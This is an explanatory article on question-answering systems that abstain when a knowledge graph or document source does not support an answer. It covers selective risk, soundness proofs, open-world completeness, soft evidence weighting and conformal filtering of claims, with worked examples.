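# Question answering that abstains when its sources do not support an answer

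## Answering only what a source supports

Some question-answering systems answer only when a source supports the answer, and otherwise abstain. The source is either a set of documents or a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts that each join two entities by a relation. Most recent systems of this kind contain a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. On its own, a language model will write a fluent answer to almost any question, so fluency doesn't show whether an answer has support. Checking the answer against a source does, and the system can abstain when it finds no support. A supported answer can still be false because the source itself may be wrong, and many of the hard questions about these systems arise from this problem.

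### Knowledge graphs and documents

A knowledge graph records each fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. In Wikidata, a public graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, one triple gives Rome as the painter Artemisia Gentileschi's place of birth. Wikidata identifies her by a number because different people can share a name.

In *Towards Verifiable Generation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) built a system that answers biographical questions from this graph. Software finds the names in the question and retrieves every entity with one of those names, along with all the triples that directly involve that entity. The name Anne Hathaway matches both the American actress and Shakespeare's wife, so the system keeps the candidate with the most neighbouring entries that also occur in the question. It then turns the triples into plain text for the language model. If it keeps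 the wrong Anne Hathaway, the answer will be about the wrong woman even if every later step works correctly.

Documents don't have the fixed form of a knowledge graph. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program ranks passages by how relevant they seem, and a language model reads the top few along with the question. Documents can contain much that nobody has put into a graph, but a program has to interpret the prose, and a passage about the right person may omit the fact needed to answer the question.

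Neither kind of source contains everything. Li and colleagues have their model write "NA" after any statement that needs a fact missing from the knowledge graph. In one example, the model cites a triple for Artemisia's birth in Rome and puts "NA" after her date of birth. This is milder than full abstention because the reader still gets the date, with a warning attached, whereas a stricter system would leave it out.

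### From the question to an answer or an abstention

Take a fictional graph with two triples.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mara Lind | directs | Halden Museum |
| Halden Museum | stands in | Torvik |

A user asks in which town the museum that Mara Lind directs stands. No triple joins Mara Lind to a town, so the system has to chain the two facts. It goes roughly like this:

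1. The system reads the question and turns it into a search: find the museum that Mara Lind directs, then the town where that museum stands.
2. It looks for evidence and finds both triples.
3. It forms a candidate answer, "Torvik".
4. It splits the answer, with the reasoning behind it, into claims, meaning single statements that it can check separately. Here they are that Mara Lind directs the Halden Museum and that the Halden Museum stands in Torvik.
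5. A component called the checker decides whether each claim is supported, that is, whether the source states it or it follows from what the source states.
6. If every claim passes, the system answers. If one fails, the system can search again, with other words or in another place, and if that fails too it abstains.

The checker can be a simple lookup when the source is a graph, but for documents it is usually another learned model, which reads a claim and a passage and can misjudge whether the passage supports the claim. If the second triple were deleted, the system should abstain, because nothing in the graph would support the claim about Torvik. It can abstain by just saying "I don't know" or by adding that the graph gives no location for the museum.

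Not every system has all of these steps. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) starts from a system for scientific claims and removes the splitting, checking and abstaining steps one at a time. Without splitting, the checker has to judge a compound claim as a whole. Without abstaining, the system must answer however weak the evidence is, so the earlier steps can only affect which answer it gives.

Step 5 is harder with documents because the support for one answer may be spread across several passages. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a checker that takes each pair of claim and passage and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. A second, simpler model combines these probabilities into one verdict on the whole answer (supported, refuted or insufficient), and the system answers only if the verdict is "supported".

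How a system combines evidence from several passages affects which answers it accepts. A system that relies on its single best passage may accept "Torvik" because an article says the Halden Museum is in Torvik, even if no passage connects Mara Lind with that museum. A system that averages over passages can miss a clear contradiction in one of them when a dozen others are irrelevant. On questions that need facts from more than one place, Qiu and colleagues scored 0.91 with their method and 0.65 with averaging, where 1 is perfect. Both methods used the same kind of checker. The answers were short and made one claim each, so the result may not hold for long ones.

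### Supported and true

Now keep the question about Mara Lind's museum fixed and let the facts vary. Four things can happen.

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Supported** | The graph places the museum in Torvik, and it does stand there. The system answers "Torvik". | The museum has moved to Brenvik and nobody has updated the graph. The system answers "Torvik". |
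| **Unsupported** | The graph gives no location. The language model guesses "Torvik", which happens to be right. The system abstains. | The graph gives no location. The language model guesses "Brenvik", but the museum stands in Torvik. The system abstains. |

Checking an answer against the graph cannot detect that a supported answer is false, because the answer and the graph agree. The system uses the same triples and steps, and produces the same output, whether or not the museum has moved, so only information from outside the graph could distinguish the two cases. A supported answer is true if the source is true, the system has read both the source and the question correctly, and its rules of inference are valid. The museum's move to Brenvik made the source false. A user who traces the incorrect answer back to the graph will still find the triple that the system cited.

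A system that abstains whenever its source doesn't support an answer will withhold some true answers. A fact missing from a graph may still be true (the open-world assumption), but a strict system withholds all such facts, even those the language model would have got right. It withholds more true answers when the source covers fewer facts.

Writers on language models make a similar distinction in different terms. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates faithfulness, which is adherence to the input, from factuality, which is correctness about the world. Failures of either kind are called "hallucinations", so a developer who reports fewer hallucinations may mean fewer unsupported answers or fewer false ones. The table shows how much these two numbers can differ.

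### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk measure how a system that abstains performs. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 600 and gets 48 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 48/600, or 8%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this with a function *g*(*x*) that equals 1 when the system answers question *x* and 0 when it abstains, and a loss ℓ that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

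coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[ℓ · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

E is the average over all questions. In the example, the numerator of the risk is 48/1,000 = 0.048, so the risk is 0.048/0.60 = 8%, as before.

Neither number shows how many correct answers are lost through abstention. Suppose the same system would get 200 of the 1,000 questions wrong if it had to answer them all. By declining 400, it has avoided 152 errors but also withheld 248 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which differs between a hospital and a pub quiz.

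A system that always abstains makes no errors, but it is useless. Its coverage is zero, and its selective risk is 0/0, which is undefined. Low risk therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two usual approaches, which are maximizing coverage while keeping risk below a set limit and minimizing risk while keeping coverage above a set limit. The standard tool for the first is a calibrated threshold, which engineers tune on questions with known answers.

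Papers differ in what they count as an error. Qiu and colleagues define risk with a formula of the same form, but they count an answer as unsafe when the evidence does not support it, so the outdated "Torvik" is safe by their definition. A reported risk of 8% can therefore mean either that 8% of the answers were false or that 8% lacked support. The rate of unsupported answers does not limit how many answers are false.

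### Checks and confidence

The older method of abstention uses the model's own confidence and needs no source. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to image-labeling programs, which score every possible label. Their program declined to label an image whenever the highest score fell below a threshold.

The two methods can give different results when the location triple is removed from the Halden graph. A language model whose training text mentioned the museum may still assign Torvik a probability close to 1, so a confidence rule lets it answer, whereas a check against the graph makes it abstain. The methods can also differ when the graph contains the location. If the museum is obscure, the model may have low confidence in any location, and the check then permits an answer that a confidence rule would have blocked.

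*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trains a model on pairs of examples that have the same question and correct answer. The model learns to answer when the source contains the deciding evidence and to abstain on the copy where that evidence is missing. A model that relies on how familiar the question is will treat both examples the same way and get one wrong. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026), the model can return "unknown" instead of true or false, and it reports its confidence separately, as a number between 0 and 1.

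In practice, checking for support overlaps with measuring confidence, because a learned checker's judgement is itself more or less confident. Qiu and colleagues take the estimated probability that the evidence supports the answer, subtract a penalty for signs of uncertainty such as conflicting passages, and let the system answer only if the result clears a threshold. This result is also a confidence score, but it measures confidence that the evidence is sufficient. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) is closer still to the older, confidence-based method. Its system searches the web and scholarly papers, runs code where that helps, and returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". The model itself judges whether the evidence is enough, and it may name its internal knowledge as the only evidence, which makes the verdict hard to distinguish from plain confidence.

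### Early history

The option to decline came from machines that read characters. C. K. Chow derived the best rule for it in 1957 and analyzed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct reading and *t* for a rejection, the machine should reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading is below 1 − *t*. With *t* at 0.1, it rejects any character whose most likely reading has a probability below 90%. Chow pointed out that rejection also discards readings that would have been correct. By his equations, rejecting slightly more characters at that setting discards about nine correct readings for every error it removes. The rule requires the true probabilities, which Chow conceded are seldom known.

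Reading comprehension tests ask a program to answer questions from a given paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) observed in *Know What You Don't Know* that the standard test guaranteed an answer in every paragraph, so a program could pick the likeliest phrase without checking whether the paragraph supported it. Their new version, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs seem to answer but do not. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty that the paragraph mentions but does not name. The paragraph does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which a program could mistake for the answer. The best program they tried scored 66.3 out of 100, against 89.5 for people. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions had no answer and abstaining earned full marks on those.

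Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined when a source supports a statement in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* is attributable to a part *P* of a source, such as a web page or a piece of a knowledge graph, if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". The listener may do some reasoning, so a passage that gives George Harrison's birth as February 1943 and his first solo album as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. They deliberately didn't require the statement to be true, and held that judging its truth requires a separate assessment of the source's quality.

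*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind language model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. It outputs "I don't know" when a second model, trained on human preferences, scores the answer and quotation too low. On a small set of factual questions, raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported. When it declined to give the lowest-scoring 30% of answers, that share rose to over 90% of the remainder.

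The team then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters accepted false answers even though they had been instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. The gap would presumably be smaller on everyday questions. But Menick and colleagues also identified a cause that better raters would not remove. If no web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, GopherCite can find a quote to support the false answer but not the true one.

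## Proofs of soundness relative to a source

A system is sound relative to its source if every answer it gives follows from that source. When the source is a knowledge graph and the system reasons by fixed rules, its designers can prove that it is sound. They can also prove that its answers are true if the stored facts are true and the rules are valid. Both proofs are short, but ensuring that their assumptions hold is harder. Some ordinary questions also can't be answered from a list of true facts unless the list is complete.

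### Closure and certificates

Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, prove both properties for a design that they have not yet tested. Their system stores facts as triples and has a set of rules, each of which adds a conclusion when certain other facts are present. For the question about the town where Mara Lind's museum stands, one rule is enough:

If X directs Y and Y stands in Z, then X directs a museum in Z.

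Every relation in the design has a fixed subject type and object type. If "directs" can join only a person to a museum, Y has to be a museum, so the rule is valid.

Now apply every rule wherever the stored facts meet its conditions, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The result is the closure of the facts under the rules. Write *E* for the stored facts, and *T*(*X*) for a set of facts *X* together with everything that one application of a rule adds to it. The rounds then form a growing chain, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

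*E* ⊆ *T*(*E*) ⊆ *T*(*T*(*E*)) ⊆ … ⊆ Cl(*E*)

The chain must stop, because finitely many entities and relations allow only finitely many triples. In the Halden graph, the first round adds one fact, that Mara Lind directs a museum in Torvik, and the second round adds none. An answer follows from the graph if it is in the closure.

Without the rule, the system could still follow the path from Mara Lind to the museum to Torvik and show the user both triples. But Wang and Wu do not let it treat that path as a fact about Lind and Torvik. This is sensible because many paths mean very little. For example, if Lind once met an architect born in Torvik, the graph connects her to the town in two steps, but we can infer little from that.

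A derived fact comes with a certificate, which lists each fact and rule behind it. Here is the one for Torvik.

| Line | Statement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mara Lind directs the Halden Museum | Stored fact |
| 2 | The Halden Museum stands in Torvik | Stored fact |
| 3 | Mara Lind directs a museum in Torvik | The rule above, applied to lines 1 and 2 |

Each stored fact also has a record of the document it came from, the place in that document, and the date. A simple program can check the certificate by looking up lines 1 and 2 and confirming that line 3 fits the rule. This takes time proportional to the length of the certificate, even if finding the derivation took a long search.

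In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train language models to write proofs that a program can check. Each step lists the premises it uses, and a solver (a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together) searches for a case where those premises are true and the conclusion is false. Later steps may rely on the conclusion only if no such case exists. In one example, a model infers that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager. The check rejects this step because Alex has access as an engineer. The problems come with their premises already written in formal logic, so the experiments don't test whether a system can correctly translate ordinary prose into logic.

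Certificates also help with corrections. Wang and Wu give each stored fact a variable, multiply the variables of facts that a derivation uses together, and add up alternative derivations. The expression for the Torvik conclusion is *x*₁*x*₂. If a curator learns that the museum has moved and removes line 2, *x*₂ becomes 0, so the product becomes 0 and the conclusion is removed too. If the graph also stored the conclusion directly as a third fact, the expression would be *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃, and the conclusion would remain after line 2 was removed, even though the third fact might be just as out of date.

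### The soundness theorem

The theorem needs an "intended model", meaning the state of the world that the graph is supposed to describe. It has two assumptions. Wang and Wu call them source correctness (every stored fact is true in the model) and rule soundness (whenever a rule's conditions hold in the model, so does its conclusion). Given both, every fact in the closure is true in the model. The proof goes round by round:

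1. Before the first round there are only stored facts, and these are true by source correctness.
2. Suppose that every fact is true after some number of rounds. A fact that the next round adds is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are among those true facts. By rule soundness, the new fact is true as well.
3. No round can therefore add a false fact. The rounds end at the closure, so everything in the closure is true.

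If the museum has moved to Brenvik, source correctness fails and the theorem gives no assurance about Torvik. Wang and Wu state that mathematics cannot show a source to be correct just because a system has taken it in.

Wang and Wu add a result about the learned parts of the system, such as the search program and the language model. Replacing any of these can change which certified facts the system finds but not what counts as certified, because the system accepts a fact only with a valid certificate. They concede that this follows almost immediately from the design. In practice, it means an engineer can install a new language model without redoing the proof.

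A sound system can still fail to find everything in the closure. It will miss a certified fact if the search starts from the wrong entities, if every path to the fact is longer than the search allows, or if the path uses a sequence of relations the designers have not permitted. An engineer can find the cause by relaxing one limit at a time and rerunning the search.

The theorem is also limited to the facts that the system passes to the language model as certified. The model could still garble those facts in its final wording, so the system also has to check the finished answer before treating it as supported.

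### Four premises for a true answer

The proof starts from stored facts and covers what the rules add to them. A working system must first translate documents into those facts and the user's question into a query, and either translation can be wrong.

For documents, Wang and Wu distinguish between whether a passage asserts a fact, which anyone can check by rereading it, and whether an extraction program reports that it does. They require an independent check before a fact enters the graph, perhaps by a person or a second extraction program, and they recommend publishing how often that check lets errors through. A second program may still misread an awkward sentence in the same way as the first.

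The question poses the same problem. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that a solver's guarantee applies to the formula it receives, not to what the person originally wrote. If the translation is wrong, the system issues what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. They found research that measures such mistranslation in legal reasoning, but none for fact-checking.

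The theorem's two assumptions and the two translations are the four conditions named earlier for a supported answer to be true. Neither paper groups the four together.

| Premise | How it could fail in the Halden example |
| --- | --- |
| The source is true | The museum has moved to Brenvik, but the article still places it in Torvik. |
| The system read the source correctly | The article places the museum's archive in Torvik, and the extraction program stores this as the museum's location. |
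| The system read the question correctly | The user asks where the museum stood in 1990, and the system drops the year. |
| The rules are valid | A rule infers that directors live in the town where their museum stands, so the system gives Torvik as Lind's home. |

In each row, the system can produce a certificate in which every line passes a check against the graph and the rules. Depending on the row, finding the error requires comparing the article with the world, the triple with the article, the query with the question, or the rule with cases where it might fail.

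An answer can still be right when a premise is false, since errors sometimes cancel out. An answer can also be true but misleading. Kekatos and colleagues discuss claims that are logically sound but lead readers to infer more than the premises support. For example, most people told that a museum "opened on three days in May" would assume it was closed for the rest of the month.

### Why the rules have to be positive

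Wang and Wu allow only positive rules, whose conditions can require facts to be present but never absent. An example shows why this restriction matters. A fictional director, Ines Falk, has made four films: *Low Tide* (1988), *Salt Road* (1994), *The Glass Ferry* (2001) and *Winter Count* (2009). The graph contains the last three, with correct dates, but not *Low Tide*.

| Question | Answer from the graph | True answer |
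| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Falk direct *Salt Road*? | Yes | Yes |
| Which film was her first? | *Salt Road* | *Low Tide* |
| How many films has she directed? | Three | Four |
| Is it true that she directed none before 1990? | Yes | No |
| Which film is her latest? | *Winter Count* | *Winter Count* |

Three of the five answers are false even though every stored fact is true. The answer about her latest film is right only because the missing film happens to be the oldest.

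A rule that is not positive can lead a program to a false conclusion even when the rule is valid and the facts in the graph are true. For example, if Falk directed a film and directed no earlier one, then that film was her first. A program that finds no earlier film than *Salt Road* in the graph treats the condition as met and wrongly concludes that *Salt Road* was her first.

Here the proof fails at step 2, which relied on every condition being a fact already shown to be true. The condition "she directed no earlier film" rests only on the graph not listing one. Positive rules avoid the problem because adding facts never undoes their conclusions. If someone adds the earlier film *Low Tide*, Falk still directed *Salt Road*, but *Salt Road* is no longer her first film.

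A cautious system can sometimes give a weaker answer that the graph does support. Here it can safely answer "at least three films", provided that no two of the three entries are the same film under different titles.

### Open and closed worlds

The graph does not contain the claim that Falk directed *Low Tide*, so a system treats the claim as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption.

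Neither assumption works well everywhere. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout et al., 2023) illustrates this with a small graph that records only Marie Curie's Polish citizenship, although she also held Russian and French citizenship. A closed-world system correctly answers "no" when asked whether she was an Australian citizen, but it also answers "no" for France, which is wrong. An open-world system answers "unknown" to both questions, because it can never answer "no" just because a fact is missing. It also has to return an empty list when asked for prize winners who are not US citizens, because any winner's US citizenship might be missing from the graph.

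The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of employees or the membership of a major sports league, where somebody keeps a full record. It is a poor fit for graphs built from the web, because their sources have gaps, extraction programs miss facts, and editors run out of time. Razniewski and colleagues do not name a real incomplete entry as an example, because whenever they did so in earlier papers, readers completed it.

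They define completeness by comparing the graph with an ideal one that contains every true fact of the relevant kind. The graph is complete for a request if both return the same facts. Recall is the share of the ideal graph's facts that the actual graph returns, which is 3/4 for Falk's films. This only makes sense when the ideal list is reasonably well defined. A list of United Nations members can be complete, but it is hard to say whether a complete list of Albert Einstein's hobbies would include going for walks as well as playing the violin.

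### Declaring part of a source complete

A graph can be incomplete overall and still contain every film by a particular director. If its maintainers declare this, the system can conclude that the director made no films beyond those listed, while treating other missing facts as unknown.

Database researchers worked out much of the theory before language models existed. *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (Levy, 1996) examines when a database with gaps still gives complete answers. A later patent on the method, *System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers* (Levy, 1999), describes the test as whether the answer is independent of an insertion into the database. Without a declaration that the graph contains all of Falk's films, inserting *Low Tide* changes the count from three to four, so "three" fails the test. If the graph contains all four films and a true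 declaration that there are no others, no further film can be inserted, so "four" passes.

In *Completeness of Queries over Incomplete Databases*, Razniewski and Nutt (2011) developed ways to work out from such declarations whether a query has a complete answer. In *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries*, Corman, Nutt and Savković (2024) explain a test of this kind with a school database from the Italian province of Bolzano. The database is declared to contain all primary schools, all pupils at schools in the district of Merano, and all learners of English at primary schools.

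Suppose that someone requests the names of all pupils at primary schools in Merano. The test runs as follows:

1. Imagine an arbitrary pupil who belongs in the answer. Two facts must then hold in the world: the pupil attends some school, and that school is a primary school in Merano.
2. Use the declarations to see which of these facts the database must contain. The declaration about schools covers the school, and the declaration about Merano's pupils covers the pupil.
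3. Run the query on those guaranteed facts alone. It returns the imagined pupil, so it cannot miss a real one, and the answer is complete.

If the request is restricted to pupils who are learning at least one language, the query may miss the imagined pupil. That pupil might be learning German. No declaration covers learners of German, so the database may lack that fact.

Besides reporting failure, Corman and colleagues' method looks for a nearby query whose answer is complete. It can narrow the request to pupils who are learning English, which is useful for publishing a correct partial count. Or it can drop the language condition and return all the primary school pupils in Merano. That list is too long, but it is certain to include any language learner the user is trying to find. A question-answering system could do the same instead of just saying "I don't know", as long as it tells the user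 that it has changed the question.

For Falk, the declaration has to cover the facts needed to answer the question. "The graph contains every film she directed" is enough to answer "How many films did she direct?" Answering "Which was her first?" also requires the release year of every film, because a film without a date might be the earliest.

Razniewski and colleagues also describe programs that find completeness information by looking for totals in text. A biography that mentions Falk's "four films", for example, would show that the graph is missing one. Maintainers can also store negative facts directly, such as that Stephen Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics. There are too many true negative facts to store them all, so this only works for those people are likely to ask about.

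A completeness declaration can be false or go out of date. If the graph declares Falk's list complete while *Low Tide* is missing, the system will wrongly answer "three" with a valid certificate. The premise that the source is true must therefore cover its declarations too.

### One graph, two worlds

Where there is no declaration, a system needs a policy for claims that the graph neither supports nor contradicts. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that no rule that reads only the graph, the question and the claim can keep all such claims that are true and reject all that are false.

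Take the Halden graph without its location triple, and the claim that the museum stands in Torvik. Two worlds are compatible with this graph:

- In one world, the museum stands in Torvik and nobody has recorded it.
- In the other, the museum stands in Brenvik and nobody has recorded that.

The rule receives the same input in both worlds, so it makes the same decision in both. Keeping the claim is wrong in the Brenvik world, where the claim is false, and rejecting it is wrong in the Torvik world, where the claim is true. The rule therefore fails in one of the two worlds, which completes the proof.

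Making the rule random doesn't help. If it keeps the claim with probability *r*, it is wrong with probability *r* in the Brenvik world and 1 − *r* in the Torvik world. These probabilities add up to 1 for any *r*, so changing *r* only moves errors from one world to the other.

Li and Song use a question from a public test set that asks when the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won the World Series. A graph might contain the link from Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants but lack the link from the Giants to their 2014 title. A better search of that graph cannot recover the missing link.

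Information from outside the source can help. A language model's training data may have included text about the Halden Museum, in which case the model's prediction is some evidence of the museum's location. But the proof still applies to any two worlds in which the model's prediction is also the same, for instance because the museum is too obscure to appear in the training data.

The proof does not establish how often the two kinds of error occur, and a claim's absence from a nearly complete graph can be good evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a graph has a recall of 90%, meaning that it contains 90% of the true facts of some kind, and contains no false ones. A claim of that kind has a probability of 0.6 before a search that finds nothing. The search had a 10% chance of finding nothing if the claim is true, and was certain to find nothing if it is false, so the probability drops to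 0.06/(0.06 + 0.40), or about 0.13. With a recall of 30%, it drops only to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.40), or about 0.51, so the empty search is weak evidence. Kekatos and colleagues complain that people routinely treat the lack of a path in a graph as a sign of falsehood. How bad a mistake this is depends on the recall, which is often unknown.

### Four kinds of evidence

Li and Song sort claims into four statuses, so that a gap in the graph does not get the same label as a contradiction:

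- **Supported:** the graph contains sufficiently reliable evidence for the claim. The triple that places the museum in Torvik supports "the museum stands in Torvik".
- **Contradicted:** the graph contains reliable evidence against it. If the graph places the museum in Torvik and also records that it has only one site, it contradicts "the museum stands in Brenvik".
- **Unsupported:** the graph contains neither. This is the status of any claim about the museum's location once the location triple is gone.
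- **Out of schema:** the graph has no way to express the claim. A graph with relations for directors and towns cannot express that the museum's staff are friendly.

The statuses call for different remedies. More searching may find support for an unsupported claim, but searching this graph further will not help determine whether the staff are friendly.

### Hard and soft use of the graph

A hard rule excludes every candidate answer that the graph does not support. Li and Song propose a soft alternative for incomplete graphs, which lowers the probability of an unsupported answer without bringing it to zero. Each candidate *a* starts with the probability *p*(*a*) that the language model gives it. The graph assigns it a penalty *E*(*a*), which is larger when the evidence fits it less well. A strength λ sets how much the penalties count:

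new probability of *a* = *p*(*a*) · e^(−λ*E*(*a*)) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the numerators over all candidates, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks who composed the music for *Salt Road*. The graph lists Tomas Berg, but the language model gives Lea Holm a probability of 0.6 and Berg 0.4. A film can have two composers, so the graph does not contradict Holm, but it doesn't support her either. Let Holm's penalty be 1 and Berg's 0, and let the penalty strength be 2. Holm's numerator is then 0.6 × e^(−2), or about 0.081, and Berg's stays at 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.17 for Holm and 0.83 for Berg.

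| Strength λ | Holm (unsupported) | Berg (supported) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.405 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Hard rule | 0 | 1 |

The soft rule becomes the hard rule as its strength grows without bound. An infinite penalty for missing support has the same effect, so Li and Song cap that penalty at a finite value. They also want the penalty to be larger when there is good reason to think the graph is complete, and they want to penalize contradicted answers more than unsupported ones.

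The formula is the unique solution to a reasonable problem, which is to find new probabilities that keep the average penalty low while moving as little as possible from the model's original ones. The quantity to minimize is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, plus λ times the average penalty. In the example, leaving the probabilities unchanged gives 0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.20. Excluding Holm gives ln(1/0.4) + 0, or about 0.92. The soft solution gives about 0.73, and Li and Song prove that this is the minimum.

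Soft weighting is also less sensitive than a hard rule to small errors in the evidence. They prove that if every penalty is off by at most δ, no probability changes by more than tanh(λδ), where λ is the strength of the weighting and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For errors of up to 0.1, that limit is about 0.20 at a strength of 2 and about 0.46 at a strength of 5, so errors in the graph can change the probabilities more when the graph is given more weight. Under a hard rule, one overlooked triple is enough to remove the correct answer.

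The new probabilities don't measure how likely each answer is to be true. If Holm wrote the music but the film's credits wrongly name Berg, the weighting has raised the probability of the false answer from 0.40 to 0.83. The weighting also can't raise the probability of an answer that the language model never proposed, because a probability of zero stays at zero.

With a hard rule, every answer can have a certificate, but the system excludes true answers whenever their evidence is missing. A soft rule keeps those answers available for another search, but if the system returns its most probable candidate, it is no longer sound relative to the source. At a strength of 0.3, it would answer "Holm" even though nothing in the graph supports that answer.

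Li and Song accept hard rules where someone has certified that the graph is complete for the relation, and for purposes such as enforcing grammar or safety policies. For open graphs, they argue that soft weighting is the better default. That seems right for deciding which candidates to investigate, but much less so for deciding what to assert. Wang and Wu's design in effect uses both soft weighting and hard rules. It uses learned scores to rank unproved hypotheses and guide the search for evidence, but no score can turn a hypothesis into a certified fact.

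### Abstention and its price

The two-worlds proof assumes that a rule must either keep a claim or reject it. When the graph gives no location for the museum, a system that can abstain can instead report that the claim is unsupported. That report is true in both the Torvik world and the Brenvik world, so the system avoids asserting a false claim or denying a true one.

A strict system has lower coverage, and the loss grows quickly when an answer needs several facts. If the graph contains each necessary triple with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it contains all three triples for a three-step question with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. A strict system can then answer at most about 73% of such questions correctly, even if every other part works perfectly. Real gaps tend to cluster, as Li and Song point out, because a search that misses one entity can miss everything connected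 to it, so the true figure can differ considerably from 73%.

A system can also take a middle course between answering everything and answering only with a certificate, by answering when a score for its support passes a threshold. Li and Song show that a threshold of 0.9 would keep the share of wrong answers at or below 10% if the score is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Establishing calibration requires a comparison with answers whose truth is known from a source other than the graph, because a good match with the graph doesn't show how often answers are correct.

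## Statistical limits on the share of wrong answers

Nobody can prove in advance which decisions a learned checker will get right when it reads documents, so the proofs for knowledge graphs don't extend to it. Engineers can instead run the whole system on questions with known answers, count its mistakes, and use the count to limit how often its later answers are wrong.

### When answering is worth the risk

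How strict the limit should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and with *c* = 9, it should answer only when *p* is above 0.9. This is Chow's rule for character readers on a different scale, with his rejection penalty *t* equal to 1/(1 + *c*).

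*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the rule in the instructions of ordinary tests. The instructions would tell the model the confidence *t* it needs to answer and the penalty for a mistake, *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 9 points at *t* = 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule to train and score models, with the caveat that an incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its own probability of success. If a system reports 0.95 confidence on answers that are right only 80% of the time, then with a 9-point penalty each of those answers loses a point on average (0.8 − 9 × 0.2), even though the reported confidence is above the 0.9 threshold.

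The methods below set a cutoff on the score based on which answers to labeled questions were right, so the score doesn't need to be a true probability.

### Filtering claims step by step

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the filtering method that most of this work builds on. It adapted conformal prediction, an older technique that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. Listing every possible answer to an open question is impractical, so the method uses a response to represent the set of all more specific statements that would make it true. Removing a claim makes the response vaguer, which enlarges that set.

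In practice, the method works like this:

1. Run the system on a sample of questions (the calibration set), split each response into claims, and label every claim right or wrong.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto prompted GPT-4 for theirs, while systems that retrieve documents can use the similarity between the claim and the passages.
3. For each response, record the highest score of any wrong claim. If the response has no wrong claim, record minus infinity.
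4. Sort the *n* recorded values from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error target. This is the cutoff.
5. In every later response, drop the claims that score at or below the cutoff.

With 99 calibration responses and an error target of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest value, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this value is 0.70 and a new response makes four claims about the Halden Museum.

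| Claim | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mara Lind directs it | 0.93 | Kept |
| It stands in Torvik | 0.88 | Kept |
| It opened in 1931 | 0.70 | Dropped |
| Ines Falk shot a film there | 0.41 | Dropped |

The proof is by counting. The new response also has a highest-scoring wrong claim, although nobody has labeled it. If the 100 questions could equally well have come in any order (statisticians call them exchangeable), the new response's value is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no higher than the cutoff and the filter removes every wrong claim. So the chance that a wrong claim survives is at most 10%. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that, if no values tie, the share of error-free responses exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), which is one percentage point here.

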